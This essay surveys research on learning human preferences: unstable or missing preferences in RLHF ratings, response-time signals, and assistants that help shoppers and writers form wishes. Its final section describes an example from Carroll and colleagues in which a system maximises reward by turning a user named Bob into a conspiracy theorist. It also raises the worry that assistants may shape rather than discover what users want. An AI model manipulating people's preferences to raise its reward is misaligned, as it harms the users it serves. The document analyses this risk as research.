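Several recent proposals would stop forcing people to state a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational, and that people should be able to report that two options are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) accepts reports of incomparability as feedback and replaces the single reward with a separate one for each of a person's objectives.

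*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that the answer matters because if someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona without preferring it, her choice reveals nothing about her values, even if a system learns to predict it accurately. Adding an "incomparable" button wouldn't resolve this, because pressing it, like answering "I don't know," could mean either that she has no preference or that she doesn't know what it is.

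Researchers often discard doubtful answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses from a language model and said whether one was much better, slightly better, or about the same. When they repeated 75 comparisons, they favored the same response 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better and 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, chance could explain the difference. The researchers tested their models only on the stronger judgments. This removes many of the cases in which a preference might be unknown or missing, so good results on the rest are weak evidence of how a model handles doubt.

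Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should first check whether people's answers express preferences. They accept that choosing A in 75 percent of contexts can amount to a weak preference, but point out that random utility models don't distinguish someone with a weak preference from someone with none.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange with a language model more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to missing attitudes, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real view that was not yet firm.

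These labels depend largely on what people were rating. Ghafouri and colleagues think nobody has reason to hold a stable preference about a greeting, whereas a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive. That is sensible, but the changing scores don't prove it, because a person might have had a definite view of greetings and used the scale carelessly.

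Their advice to exclude or downweight the least stable answers also makes more sense if the person has no preference than if the preference is unknown. If a woman has an unknown preference and each of her answers has a 60 percent chance of matching it, 25 answers together would provide evidence of what she prefers, and excluding them would lose that evidence.

In a dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters improves models trained on the data.

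Other researchers add response times instead of removing answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents them as a free signal that lets a system learn from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model in which the drift is the difference in reward between the options. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a group whose members have different preferences, and notes that standard datasets don't yet include them.

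Response times could help a developer distinguish a group of people with strong, opposed preferences, who answer quickly, from a group who all hesitate. But like the economists' method for recovering preferences from choices and response times, these methods assume that a difference exists and only estimate it.

### Assistants that help people make up their minds

Some recent systems try to help people who can't yet say what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a shopper who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot. Asking her what depth she wants is useless until someone explains it. The paper distinguishes features that a shopper can describe at once, features she must see in examples, and features that need a technical explanation.

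Saracay and colleagues say that shoppers construct preferences through conversation. In their test, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples of a feature, and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. In the model, however, each shopper has a target item from the start, and its features determine every preference she states. The conversation only makes her aware of these preferences, so the model treats them as unknown to her rather than missing.

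The assumption makes it possible to score assistants, because a recommendation is right if the shopper ends up with her target. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it had the full list of preferences but only 27.6 percent of the time after a short conversation. If a real shopper had no target, her assistant couldn't be scored this way. The sweater study doesn't show whether the shopper had a target, since nobody checked whether different examples would have led the same person to a different preference.

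*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models users as discovering their preferences rather than constructing them. It trains assistants on simulated users whose wishes form a tree. A user may know only that she wants a poem about an animal. If the assistant offers a poem about a dog, she may realize that she wants it to be about a pet, and later that she wants it to be about a cat. The assistant earns a point for each wish she discovers. Kim and colleagues say that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give an assistant more influence over what they come to want.

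With such users, an assistant would earn the same point for persuading someone to want a cat as for helping her realize that she already did. In a study with 75 people, the trained assistant improved satisfaction and saved time, but people could be equally satisfied whether it had changed their wishes or helped them discover them. A developer could randomly vary whether the assistant shows dogs or cats first and compare what people finally ask for. A large difference would suggest that the assistant is shaping people's wishes, although it could also mean that the assistant is misleading them about wishes they already had.

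### When a system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure is worth 100 by his new preferences. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his reactions as they occur scores highest by converting him.

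Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it could also lock in preferences he would have had good reason to outgrow. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

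One of the cautious objectives is useful when nobody knows whether a preference is unknown or missing. It requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have:

value of the policy by *R* ≥ value of doing nothing by *R*, for every reachable *R*.

A helper can apply the same test to an unknown preference by letting *R* range over the preferences the woman might already have. Suppose that doing nothing would leave her without A or B, which is worth 0 by any preference. If she has an unknown preference, asking first is worth 9 whichever it is. If she has none and settles when he asks, she ends up with A 60 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by a preference for A and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 by a preference for B. All of these values are above 0, so asking passes the test whether her preference is unknown or missing.

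The result changes if doing nothing would leave her with B. Doing nothing is then worth 10 by a preference for B, so asking fails the test on both readings, even though it would raise her expected result from 4 to 9 if she has an unknown preference. A free question would pass on the ignorance reading, because it would be worth 10 by either preference. It would still fail on the indeterminacy reading, because it might lead her to settle on A and so would be worth only 4 by a preference for B that she doesn't yet have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the test permits only inaction.
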